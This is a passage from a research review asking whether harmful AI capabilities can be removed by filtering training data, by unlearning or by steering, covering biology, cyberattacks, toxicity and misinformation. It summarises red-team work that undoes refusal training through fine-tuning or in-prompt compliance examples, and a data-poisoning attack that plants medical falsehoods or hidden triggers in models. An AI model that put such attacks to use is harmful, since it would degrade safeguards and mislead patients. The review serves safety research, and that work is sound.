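The correction means that unlearning can sometimes remove information, contrary to what Deeb and Roger first concluded. But the model had learned the birthdays through brief fine-tuning, and they suspect that such knowledge is shallower and easier to erase than what a model learns in pretraining. Hazardous science in a commercial model mostly comes from pretraining, so the other three datasets are a better guide to it. Only the birthday dataset used invented facts, and it is unclear whether unlearning worked on it because the facts were invented or because of how the model learned them.

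Teaching a model false science has not worked well either. O'Brien and colleagues also trained their filtered models on papers rewritten to contain incorrect biology, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and further training on the false papers often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even incorrect biology familiarised the models with the subject and helped them guess.

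Filtering held up considerably better than unlearning against further training. In Deeb and Roger's test, retraining on 628 facts brought back other knowledge that had been removed. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted training on hundreds of millions of tokens that included relevant material. The experiments used different models and measures, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but it makes sense that preventing a model from learning something would work better than erasing it later.

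### General reasoning and chemistry

Even in biology, a dangerous user would need not only facts but also the ability to plan the work, interpret results and find out why an experiment failed. These skills are as general as the ability to write a good argument, and filtering is supposed to leave them intact. A filtered model could therefore still help a person who already had the missing facts.

Removing hazardous facts can still be worthwhile because a project may fail without them, however well the model reasons. Persuasive misinformation rarely depends on any particular fact.

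More capable models may also be better at working out what a filter removed. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weak by current standards, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training the unfiltered one when it reached about 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions. Rathi and Radford, and separately Maiwald and colleagues, found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which is reassuring, but neither group tested models that could reason at length or search for information. O'Brien's group suspects that filtering works better on precise knowledge than on general tendencies, and reasoning about a dangerous project may not be clearly one or the other.

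The evidence on chemistry is even less certain, because the filtering experiments with the most detailed results targeted biology, medicine or viral proteins. In 2025, Anthropic filtered material related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of its training data. Rathi and Radford describe that work as highly effective, and Maiwald and colleagues cite it as evidence that filtering leaves other abilities largely intact. But the result covers all four subjects combined, so it doesn't show how well filtering works for chemistry alone.

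Hazardous knowledge may be harder to remove in chemistry than in biology. Much of chemistry follows from general rules that students learn early, so a model might work out more of what a filter had removed. Many industrial processes also use the same substances and reactions as dangerous ones, which would make it harder to remove knowledge of one without the other. Testing this would require training models with and without hazardous chemistry and comparing how well they handle the ordinary chemistry related to it.

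## Is cyber ability closer to scientific knowledge or to writing skill?

Raman and colleagues group cyberattacks with chemical and biological weapons as a distinct dual-use ability, whereas they treat the ability behind misinformation as foundational. That grouping fits only the part of a cyberattack that depends on precise facts about particular software, which resemble laboratory protocols. An attacker also reads code, tests ideas and corrects mistakes, as any programmer does.

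| What an attack needs | Ordinary work that needs it too | Could developers remove it without harming that work? |
|---|---|---|
| Published flaws in particular versions of a program | Checking whether a system needs an update | Mostly, but public databases list many of them |
| Commands for security tools | Testing one's own network | Mostly, but the tools come with manuals |
| Common types of programming mistake | Writing secure code and reviewing other people's | Probably not |
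| Reading unfamiliar code | Nearly all programming | No |
| Debugging | Nearly all programming | No |
| Planning a long task and continuing after failures | Any long task | No |

A programmer debugging a program looks for an input that makes it misbehave, works out why, and fixes the code. An attacker does much the same work but uses the flaw instead of fixing it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organisations. Anthropic says the improvements that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

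In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger lists known types of software vulnerability among the information that developers might remove. But he doubts that removal can help when a harmful use needs only permitted knowledge. A model that can help students with hacking contests can also help criminals, because the difference lies in the user's intent. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview reflects this difficulty. It sorts cyber requests by how often they have a harmless purpose, and places vulnerability detection among those that often do.

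The best models also find flaws that nobody has published. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. The training data presumably contained no descriptions of these flaws for a filter to remove. The model may still have recognised many of them as familiar types of mistake.

### Gains without cyber training

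Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's cyber ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and that it did not explicitly train the model for cyber tasks. In a test on open-source software with about 7,000 starting points, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview took full control of ten up-to-date programs, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, took full control of none.

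Two later models, Opus 4.8 and its successor, Opus 5, provide a better test. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it had intentionally avoided training either model on cyber tasks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares them with Mythos 5, a newer version of Mythos, with all safeguards switched off. Some of the tests require only finding a flaw, while others require writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software should not allow.

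| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of open-source targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits on the same targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working exploits in 250 attempts on part of the Firefox browser | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Complete exploits for 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser, over repeated attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated attacks with several stages, share completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

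Opus 5 produced about six times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had trained neither on cyber tasks. This is strong evidence that cyber ability can rise with general ability, but it relies on Anthropic's own account of the training, and "cyber tasks" may be a narrow category. Training a model to fix large programs, for example, also teaches it much of what an attack requires. The results suggest that leaving out targeted training is not enough to prevent the ability, but they don't show what would happen if a developer also removed security writing from the pretraining data.

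The comparison with Mythos 5 is weak evidence for the opposite view. Opus 5 matched it on many general tests and at finding flaws in open-source software, but was clearly worse at turning flaws into exploits. Exploit writing may therefore require an additional ability that a developer could choose not to develop. However, the two models probably differ in other ways too, and the gap did not appear in every test. The UK AI Security Institute judged an early version of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 on simulated networks.

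These simulated networks, called cyber ranges, require a long series of linked steps. In April 2026, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range modelled on an industrial control system. A month later, a newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It also completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in 6 of 10. By July, the early version of Opus 5 had completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10. It also reached step 22 of 23 in a similar range with basic defences, further than any earlier model, but did not complete Cooling Tower.

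Some of this progress came from persistence. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview kept getting further as its budget rose, up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic also ran a version of the Chrome test in which the testing software told Opus 5 to keep trying whenever it stopped early, and its average score rose from 9.62 to 10.14 out of 16. Persistence is useful in almost any long task, so a developer would not want to remove it.

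Other developers' models have made similar gains. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, cites sceptics who point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This could be because the ability comes with general progress, or because both companies trained their models for it.

Anthropic has also tried to lower a model's cyber ability without lowering its other abilities. In its announcement of Opus 4.7, quoted in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, the company says it experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" cyber capabilities. The model scored better than Opus 4.6 across a range of general tests, but the blogger thezvi writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that its cyber ability was about the same.

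If the experiment kept cyber ability level while other abilities rose, then cyber ability is in one sense separable from them. But cyber ability might have stayed level anyway, or Opus 4.7 may have become less willing, rather than less able, to carry out attacks. The result is also weak evidence about whether the experiment harmed programming ability, since Opus 4.7 might have been a better programmer without it.

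### Unlearning security knowledge

Unlearning gives more direct evidence about stored facts. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the knowledge measured by the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, which also tests hazardous biology. They wanted to see whether a language model could write the text used for unlearning, so that experts would not have to collect it. They had GPT-4o-mini write textbook chapters on cybersecurity for readers from primary school to PhD level, then used the 20,000 longest sentences. They compared these with text chosen by experts, a simple list of key facts, and other collections.

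The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The unlearning methods are RMU and circuit breaking, which both disrupt a model's internal activity. CTFTime is a website about hacking contests.

| Method and text used for unlearning | WMDP cybersecurity questions | Maths word problems | Ordinary exam questions on computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 50.2% | 66.0% |
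| RMU, list of key facts | 23.0% | 49.6% | 65.0% |
| RMU, text from CTFTime | 27.0% | 4.5% | 65.3% |
| Circuit breaking, model-written textbook | 23.9% | 47.7% | 33.7% |
| Circuit breaking, text chosen by experts | 26.0% | 3.7% | 26.0% |

Every version brought the WMDP score down to about 25%, the level of guessing. With RMU and the list of key facts, the model lost almost nothing else, so quiz knowledge about hacking can be quite separable. But the side effects were hard to predict. Some combinations left the model unable to do simple maths, and others removed much of its ordinary knowledge of computer security, which programmers need to write safe code. The most successful combination for Mistral lowered a Llama model's WMDP score only to 39.9%.

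The harm to programming ability is still unclear, because these tests did not involve writing or debugging code. They did not involve attacking anything either, and a model could fail the quiz and still find a flaw by reading a program. The scores may also make the methods look somewhat better than they are, since Zhu and colleagues chose the settings for each method partly by how far they lowered the WMDP score.

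Unlearned knowledge might also return. Deeb and Roger's retraining test brought back most of the WMDP knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) add in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model may rebuild a cyber ability by combining harmless knowledge it has kept. They conclude that unlearning is better suited to deleting specific data, such as private information, than to controlling abilities. Their argument is general, but it is especially plausible for cyber. A model that has forgotten a command can read the manual or try a version and see the error message, whereas a missing fact about a virus might take months of laboratory work to recover.

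Filtering would have a similar problem. Much writing about security consists of bug reports, software updates and discussions of code, from which a model also learns to program. O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter removed a small and fairly distinctive part of the training data with little measured harm to the model's other abilities. A cyber filter strict enough to remove descriptions of common security mistakes would probably also remove many explanations of how to avoid them.

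### Checking success automatically

A program can usually check whether a cyberattack works on a given system. In the Firefox test, the model had to copy a secret it could not reach without a working exploit. The Chrome test used programs that checked each stage of an attack. They repeated the final check with the computer's memory arranged differently, so a model could not pass by reusing an address that had worked once.

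Cyber ability is easier to increase than persuasion because its results can be checked automatically. A developer can reward a model for each success and run thousands of attempts without paying anyone to judge them. Training for persuasion needs either paid participants or simulated audiences such as El and Zou's.

It also makes a partial reduction less useful. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

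chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of its Firefox attempts. An attacker who can check each result needs only one success, and at that rate 25 attempts would give about a 90% chance of getting one. If a safeguard halved the success rate, the attacker would need about 51 attempts for the same chance, which may take only a little more computing time. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is not fully true because some flaws are much harder to exploit than others.

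A propagandist who generates 51 leaflets has no such check. Most readers never report whether a leaflet changed their minds, so the propagandist can't easily pick out the best one. A model that succeeds only some of the time is therefore less useful for writing persuasively than for exploiting flaws.

Outside a test, an attacker can't always keep retrying. UK AISI's ranges recorded signs of an attack, but nobody responded to them. A real security team might notice the early failures and block the attacker. An attacker with a private copy of the software can avoid this by practising on it first.

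Automatic checks also help researchers measure whether a safeguard has reduced the ability, because they can run the same attacks before and after. A comparable test of persuasion may need thousands of participants. Cyber tests still require some judgement. In ExploitGym, a set of 869 known flaws, models sometimes succeeded through a different flaw from the one they were supposed to use, so Anthropic had the same model that took the test review each success.

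### Ordering biology, cyber and persuasion

Roger distinguishes information that would be very hard to rediscover, such as virology, from information that a model could probably rediscover with enough thinking time. He puts known types of vulnerability and persuasion strategies in the second group. This suggests that biological facts are the easiest to separate from general skill, followed by cyber ability and then persuasive writing.

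| Ability | Best evidence that it is separable | Main reason for doubt | Confidence in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling hazardous biology | Filtering lowered it with little measured loss elsewhere and resisted long retraining | The filtered models were small by current standards and did not reason at length | Fairly high |
| Carrying out cyberattacks | Unlearning can remove quiz knowledge, and exploit writing can lag behind other abilities | Coding and debugging provide much of the ability | Moderate that it belongs below biology, low that it belongs above persuasion |
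| Writing persuasively | Selecting replies raised it alone, and an instruction reduced invented evidence | No experiment has lowered the whole ability while preserving honest argument | Moderate that it belongs below biology, low that it belongs below cyber |

The gap between biology and cyber is the better supported of the two. Opus 5 became much better at writing exploits without cyber training, while models that had never trained on hazardous biology stayed poor at recalling it. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the biology tests measured knowledge and the cyber tests measured performance on whole tasks. Biology might look less separable if models were tested on completing a biological project.

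Cyber ability and persuasion are harder to rank by how separable they are. The best reason to think cyber ability is more separable is that it relies more on stored facts with few other uses, such as flaws in old versions of a program. Those facts matter less as models get better at finding new flaws, so the gap between cyber ability and persuasion may shrink.

Persuasiveness and cyber ability also depend on general ability in different ways. Qwen1.5-7B was about as persuasive in single messages as much larger models, so weakening a leading model slightly would probably leave its persuasiveness almost unchanged. The ability to write exploits rises steeply among the best models, as the difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 shows. Making a leading model slightly less capable might therefore remove a large part of its cyber ability, but it would also remove some of its ability to program.

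## Does removing harmful text, or one false story, remove the ability to write it?

The biology filters relied on technical vocabulary, but misinformation can be about any subject. So can toxic text (insults, threats and slurs), which developers have filtered out of training data for years. The results give some idea of what happens when developers remove a kind of writing instead of a subject. Other researchers have tried to make a trained model unlearn a single false or misleading story.

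### Adding toxic posts to the training data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with about 1 billion parameters on different amounts of toxic text. All the models were trained on the same clean web pages, about 20 billion tokens in total. The researchers added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%, in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models at each proportion to reduce the influence of chance.

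As the share of toxic text in the training data rose to 20%, the models wrote more toxic text. But their toxicity was also easier to reduce afterwards, and this effect was largest at 10%. The table compares models trained on clean pages with models whose training data included 10% 4chan posts. In both tests, the model continues a piece of text, and an automatic tool rates the toxicity of the result from 0 to 100.

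| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean data | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 |

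While a model writes, steering shifts its internal activity away from a pattern that accompanies toxic text. Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the model trained on 4chan. Strong steering of the clean model did about as much damage as medium steering of the 4chan model, so it is fairer to compare those two results. In that comparison, the 4chan model did much better on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82, where lower is better) but slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.28 against 13.33). Its advantage is therefore less consistent than it appears in the table, although it did better on both tests under weak steering, which did little damage to either model.

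Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model represents each concept roughly as a direction in its internal activity. It has more concepts than independent directions, so some of them overlap. The researchers measure how entangled a concept is by its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement of concept i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| among all other concepts j

Here v is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means no overlap, and 1 means two concepts lie on the same line. In a toy model with 4 dimensions and 12 items to represent, the entanglement of a rare item dropped sharply when the researchers added more examples of it. If toxicity works the same way, a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity suppresses them too. Results from the models with 1 billion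 parameters modestly support this idea. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity was, on average, about one percentage point more accurate at recognising toxic text with the model trained on the most 4chan posts than with the clean one.

The first row of the table may matter more than the steering results to a developer who hopes to filter out misinformation. The model trained only on clean pages still scored 41.40 on ToxiGen. Leaving out the forum kept toxicity lower but was far from eliminating it. The clean pages probably contained some toxic text that earlier filters had missed, and many insults consist of ordinary words.

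### Training only on safe text

A stricter filter can make a model less safe. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and used the ratings to build several training sets for models with 1.7 billion parameters. They then trained every model in the same way to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

At that point nearly all the models refused nearly all harmful requests. Differences appeared after the researchers fine-tuned the models on maths word problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal training. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model complied with after this fine-tuning.

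| Pretraining data | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Text rated 0, plus rewritten versions of text rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues refusing requests based on text rated 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles explaining why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Filtering alone raised compliance by five percentage points. Every reduction came from adding text, including rewritten versions that kept the facts but changed the presentation. For example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The researchers brought compliance down to about 8% by also marking harmful passages in the training data with a special label and steering the finished model away from text likely to get that label.

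Maini and colleagues think the model trained only on safe text did worse because it was never trained on harmful material and so had not learned to respond to it. That is plausible, but its training text was also less varied, and they acknowledge that training on safe text alone risks a significant loss of factual knowledge. A model weakened in this way might also retain less of its refusal training.

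The added text mainly taught the models when to decline. Some of the refusal dialogues concerned requests for disinformation, so a model trained on them may well refuse to write the leaflet about water meters. Its training data would still include millions of pages of ordinary explanation and argument. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar approach, in which adding synthetic text to the pretraining data improved a model's default behaviour with only a marginal effect on its general capabilities. The method does not obviously require developers to filter the rest of the data. It is a promising way to change what a model tends to do, but it is not meant to remove abilities.

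### Knowledge, propensity and the missing category

These results seem to conflict with the success of filtering in biology. O'Brien and colleagues looked for the reason by attacking two of the models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on ordinary data and one on filtered data. Both had 1.7 billion parameters and had already been trained to follow instructions.

In one attack, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, for about 1,200 steps. In another, they put several examples of compliance in the prompt, without fine-tuning. They then sent each model 250 new harmful requests. GPT-4o graded whether the model complied and how correct and specific each answer was.

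On average, the filtered model and its variants resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered ones, and they were much easier to break with examples in the prompt. Filtering had given the biology models lasting protection against far more fine-tuning. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity, protected against the attacks. Training the models to give plausible but wrong instructions mostly failed.

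O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering can build lasting protection against unwanted knowledge but not against unwanted propensities. On their hypothesis, precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, so a model that never reads them can't easily reproduce it. A propensity, such as writing abuse or trying to comply with harmful requests, needs no precise information, so a model can pick it up from almost anything or from a few examples. A model may even need some familiarity with harmful behaviour to avoid it, as the groups led by Li and Maini had suggested.

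They rightly call this speculation. They count their attacks on the smaller models as evidence for it, but the experiments differ in much more than the kind of target. The biology models were four times as large, had no separate instruction training and mostly answered multiple-choice questions, while the smaller models had to refuse or comply in writing. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to filter a body of facts out of one copy of the training data and a propensity out of another, train a model on each, then attack both models in the same way.

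The hypothesis also does not cover skills. Writing a persuasive falsehood does not require precise technical information, and the skill of arguing does not come from a small subset of documents, so neither reason for expecting a filter to work on biology applies to persuasion. This is a good reason to doubt that filtering would help, but it depends on extending a speculative hypothesis beyond the cases it was proposed for.

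Evidence about toxicity is even less direct. An insult can be three words long and nobody has to believe it, whereas a misinformation leaflet has to convince its reader. The toxicity tests measure how abusive the output is and ignore its quality. Forum abuse is often unpersuasive, so a model could score as far more toxic without writing anything that would change someone's mind.

No published experiment appears to have filtered persuasive writing out of a model's pretraining data and then measured how well the model persuades people. One obstacle is deciding what to remove, because advertisements, sermons, opinion columns, court judgments, letters to the council and many scientific papers all argue for something. Another is the size of the model. In the 2024 study of political messages, models that often failed to write correct English on the assigned topic did not persuade people at all.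 Models as small as those in the toxicity experiments might be too weak for a filter to make any visible difference. Researchers would then have to train much larger models and recruit thousands of readers for each comparison.

### The cost to detection

Filtering toxic text out of a model's training data also makes the model worse at recognising toxicity. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports experiments on 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on web text that had been filtered for toxicity at different strengths. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic output but were the worst at identifying toxicity. A reversed filter, which removed the least toxic documents, produced the models that did best on every test of identifying toxicity.

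The filters also lowered performance on unrelated tasks. One that kept 76% of the text lowered average question-answering performance by 2.0%, and one that kept 61% lowered it by 2.7%. Models usually do worse with less training data, which may explain some of the loss but can't easily explain all of it, because a filter for low-quality text kept 73% of the data and raised the same average by 1.2%. The toxic pages seem to have contained something useful, perhaps a wider range of subjects and styles.

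In that study, books had more profanity and sexual content than most other sources, but also better writing. When the researchers removed books, which made up only about 7% of a large mixed collection, the model wrote less toxic text but became worse at recognising it and at answering questions. Books also contain much of the best persuasive writing, alongside history, fiction and explanation, so filtering out persuasive text would probably involve the same trade-off.

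Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they added toxic text. Their models became steadily better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan posts in the training data rose. A company that wants one model to behave politely and also moderate a forum therefore has a reason to keep some of the toxic text.

Misinformation may involve a similar trade-off, although the evidence comes from a different kind of experiment. In *PCoT* (2025), Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues gave language models information about persuasion techniques and had them look for those techniques in a text before judging whether it was disinformation. This beat competing methods by 15% on average across five models and five datasets. Information about persuasion techniques thus helps models detect disinformation.

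They added the information through the prompt and removed nothing, so their result does not show how much a filtered model would lose. It does suggest that a developer who deleted descriptions of persuasion techniques from the training data could supply them in the prompt when using the model for detection. A propagandist could also put them in a prompt, since lists of rhetorical techniques are easy to find.

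### Unlearning a narrative

Developers might have more success removing individual false stories. A false claim about an election or a vaccine has recognisable content, so they could remove it without changing the rest of the model's writing. The most detailed test of this idea concerns narrative frames, which are recurring explanations of who caused something and who is to blame.

In *Between Suppression and Collapse*, Makovska and Fletcher (2026) chose two frames that fact-checkers have tracked. The first is that NATO's expansion forced Russia into war against Ukraine, which makes Russia seem less responsible for the invasion. The second is that the United States is exploiting Taiwan and will abandon it when convenient. They tested four models with about 12 to 14 billion parameters in English, Ukrainian and two forms of written Chinese, and for each model they left out any language it wrote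 badly.

The researchers first asked each model directly for an explanation of the frame and kept the answers that presented it as the main credible account. They then used four existing unlearning methods to make the model less likely to give those answers, without supplying a better answer to learn instead. They ran the training separately for each combination of model, language, narrative and method.

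A model might stop giving the exact answers it had trained on but still repeat the frame elsewhere. To test for this, the researchers wrote prompts at four distances from the original request, a procedure they call LENS. Direct prompts ask why NATO expansion forced Russia to invade. Attributed prompts say that some commentators make this claim and ask for their reasoning. Contrastive prompts ask for a comparison with another explanation. Abstract prompts replace the names with letters, so alliance A expands near B, and B attacks C.

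Unlearning can also "work" by breaking the model, because a model that produces empty or repetitive text no longer repeats any narrative. Makovska and Fletcher saved a copy of the model every ten training steps and scored each copy on both effects:

s = (B − A) ÷ B

g = D ÷ N

score = s(1 − g)²

B is the number of answers that reproduced the frame before unlearning, and A is the number of usable answers that reproduced it afterwards. D is the number of degraded answers, and N is the total number of answers. If A is larger than B, s is set to zero.

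Suppose a model reproduces the frame in 100 of 150 answers before unlearning and in 30 afterwards, and 15 of the later answers are degraded. Then s is 0.7 and g is 0.1, so the score is 0.7 × 0.9², or about 0.57. If 60 answers were degraded and reproductions fell by the same amount, the score would be 0.7 × 0.6², or about 0.25.

The formula does not entirely separate suppression from damage. If training broke 60 of the 150 answers at random but didn't change how often the model favoured the frame in the rest, about 60 of the original 100 reproductions would survive. Then s would be 0.4 and the score about 0.14.

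The early copies had usually changed little, and many of the late ones wrote broken text, so the most useful copies came from the middle of training. For each run, the researchers used 15 answers to choose one copy, then tested it on 150. The table pools results from the selected copies.

| Kind of prompt | NATO frame: fall in reproductions | NATO frame: degraded answers | Taiwan frame: fall in reproductions | Taiwan frame: degraded answers |
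|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 74.3% | 13.6% | 77.3% | 3.5% |
| Attributed | 66.4% | 12.4% | 68.1% | 1.5% |
| Contrastive | 69.8% | 8.1% | 58.1% | 2.0% |

The models were trained only on direct prompts, so the falls in the lower rows mean that unlearning changed more than a few memorised sentences. This suggests that a narrative is at least partly separable. With one method, for example, Google's Gemma reproduced the Taiwan frame in 57 of 150 English answers before unlearning and in one afterwards. None of the answers was degraded, and Gemma's scores on two multiple-choice tests fell by 1 and 4 percentage points.

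The four methods had opposite effects on Qwen in the two Chinese scripts. In Simplified Chinese, all four nearly eliminated the Taiwan frame from its answers, reducing reproductions from 45 to between zero and four. In Traditional Chinese, all four made the frame more common, increasing reproductions from 64 to between 88 and 103. A developer therefore could not assume that a method that had worked in one setting would work in another.

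### What the narrative runs changed

Some of the runs that appeared to succeed also damaged abilities the model was supposed to keep. Makovska and Fletcher measured each model's perplexity on a set of reference answers it should have retained. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. For the successful Gemma run, it rose only from about 1.5 to 1.7. TAIDE, a model adapted for Taiwan, got a perfect score of 1.0 for suppressing the Taiwan frame in English, but its perplexity rose from about 1.9 to 220.

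In that run, TAIDE's accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points on one multiple-choice test and did not change on the other test. A model can evidently still choose the right answers after its writing has changed a great deal. Because persuasion depends on writing, multiple-choice scores are weak evidence that unlearning has left honest persuasion intact.

The models' answers suggest that unlearning did not remove the frames. After unlearning, Gemma's answer to a contrastive prompt was that Russia had chosen to invade and had falsely blamed NATO expansion. The model still had to represent the frame to reject it. Makovska and Fletcher conclude that unlearning shifted the models' explanations but probably did not erase the narrative. They also think the opposing accounts were already in the models, hidden by more dominant ones.

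The results from the direct prompts support the same conclusion. These prompts contain the claim, so a model can defend it without remembering it. Unlearning reduced how often the models endorsed a story that the user had just supplied, which is a change in propensity. This is still encouraging for a developer who only wants a chatbot to stop repeating a particular story, but it does not show that the models had lost the ability to argue for it.

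Unlearning also damaged some useful abilities. One prompt for Lapa, a Ukrainian model, was a request to summarise the view, attributed to some sources, that the war is a consequence of NATO expansion. Lapa summarised it before unlearning, but afterwards replied that the war resulted from Russian aggression and not from NATO expansion. That answer would not help a student or fact-checker who needs to know what a propagandist claims.

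Removing one misleading account also did not always leave an accurate one, because the training taught the model what to avoid but not what was true. After unlearning the Taiwan frame, Gemma explained "abandonment narratives" as a story about Taiwan's origins as a temporary wartime base that the communist victory in China had made unnecessary. This garbled history has little to do with the claim that the United States will abandon Taiwan.

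Answers to abstract prompts gave a small sign that the original associations remained. In a special set of these prompts, which referred to countries only by letters, the researchers counted answers that named the real countries and repeated the frame. After unlearning, such answers rose from 0 to 43 of 27,720 for the NATO frame and from 40 to 68 for the Taiwan frame. These rates are tiny, at most about one answer in 400, but unlearning should have lowered them.

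These counts are approximate because an automatic classifier decided which answers reproduced a frame. One person labelled 381 answers by hand to check it. Of the answers the classifier flagged in that set, about 74% did give the frame dominant credibility, and the classifier found about 76% of all the answers that did. The hand-labelled answers all came from direct prompts before unlearning, so the classifier may be less reliable on the strange text that some models wrote afterwards. The researchers did not test how easily retraining would restore the narratives, and no human readers judged whether the remaining answers were persuasive.

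### Climate claims and other languages

Research on simpler claims gives somewhat stronger grounds for thinking a falsehood can be removed. In *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models* (2024), Fore, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned open-weight models on true and false statements about the climate. They then compared three ways of correcting the models they had taught false claims: unlearning, further fine-tuning, and giving the model reliable documents to consult.

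They found that unlearning could be effective for these claims, although earlier work had found it ineffective for removing private information. Training on the false claims did not necessarily make the models less accurate on other subjects, which suggests that a developer who ran only general tests could miss the problem. As with the invented birthdays, however, the models had learned the material through recent fine-tuning. A falsehood that appears thousands of times in the pretraining data, in many different wordings, may be much harder to remove.

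Lu and Koehn (*Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs*, 2024) found that when they introduced false information to models in one language, the models repeated it in others. Unlearning with only English text did not adequately remove the false information, and could even reinforce it in other languages. To remove it in every language, they had to unlearn the harmful answers both in English and in the language in which the model had first learned them.

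A falsehood can therefore spread between languages within a model, even though the French and Chinese versions of a rumour share hardly any words. The model presumably stores some of the rumour's content in a form that several languages use. This fits the idea that the falsehood is a piece of knowledge, and it also means that a developer who searches for particular phrases will miss part of it.

### Planting a false claim

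If a falsehood is stored knowledge, people should be able to add it as well as remove it. Alber and colleagues tested this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) by simulating an attacker who plants false medical articles in the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on standard medical tests.

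The attack increased a model's output of particular falsehoods without changing its measured medical ability, so the two were clearly separable in this case. Such a change can also require very little text. One token in 100,000 is a far smaller share than even the lenient biology filter removed, so a filter would have to be extremely accurate to catch it.

An attacker may not need more text to poison a larger model. Makovska and Fletcher cite Souly and colleagues, who found that the number of documents needed stayed nearly constant as models grew, although those attacks planted hidden triggers rather than false claims. False stories may also reach models without a deliberate attack on the training data. Makovska and Fletcher cite a June 2024 test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which ten leading chatbots repeated Russian disinformation about a third of the time.

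Poisoning changes what a model says about a vaccine or a drug, but these results don't show that it makes the model better at arguing. A poisoned model may mislead a patient who asks an innocent question and doesn't know the claim in the answer is false. A propagandist doesn't need a poisoned model, because he can ask an unpoisoned one to argue for the same claim.

A specific falsehood thus behaves much like other knowledge. People can add it to a model with a small amount of text, it carries over between languages, and unlearning can sometimes suppress it. Doing so does not obviously remove the ability to argue for a new falsehood. None of these studies tested this directly, though a test would have been fairly easy. After unlearning the NATO frame, researchers could have asked Gemma for a leaflet defending an unrelated false claim, such as the one about the water meters, and had people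 rate it alongside the original model's. An equally convincing leaflet would have meant that unlearning had removed the story but not the skill. If the leaflet was worse, they would have needed to test an honest leaflet too, to see whether the model had become worse at persuasive writing in general.

Removing stories one at a time would also be slow. Makovska and Fletcher trained separately for every narrative and language, so ten narratives in ten languages would take a hundred training runs for each model, and they did not test what happens when several are combined. Developers would also have to keep up with new stories. The operators of the website DC Weekly published them every day, and a developer can make a model unlearn a story only after someone has noticed it.

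## Do studies of model internals find a separate component for persuasion or deception?

If one part of a network produced persuasive falsehoods and did nothing else, a developer could disable it instead of making the model unlearn false stories one at a time. Researchers have searched models for parts like this, but mostly for parts that produce harmful behaviour in general.

Each layer of a language model represents every token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. The list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular way for the numbers to change together. If the activations for angry texts tend to lie further along some direction than those for calm texts, that direction distinguishes anger from calm.

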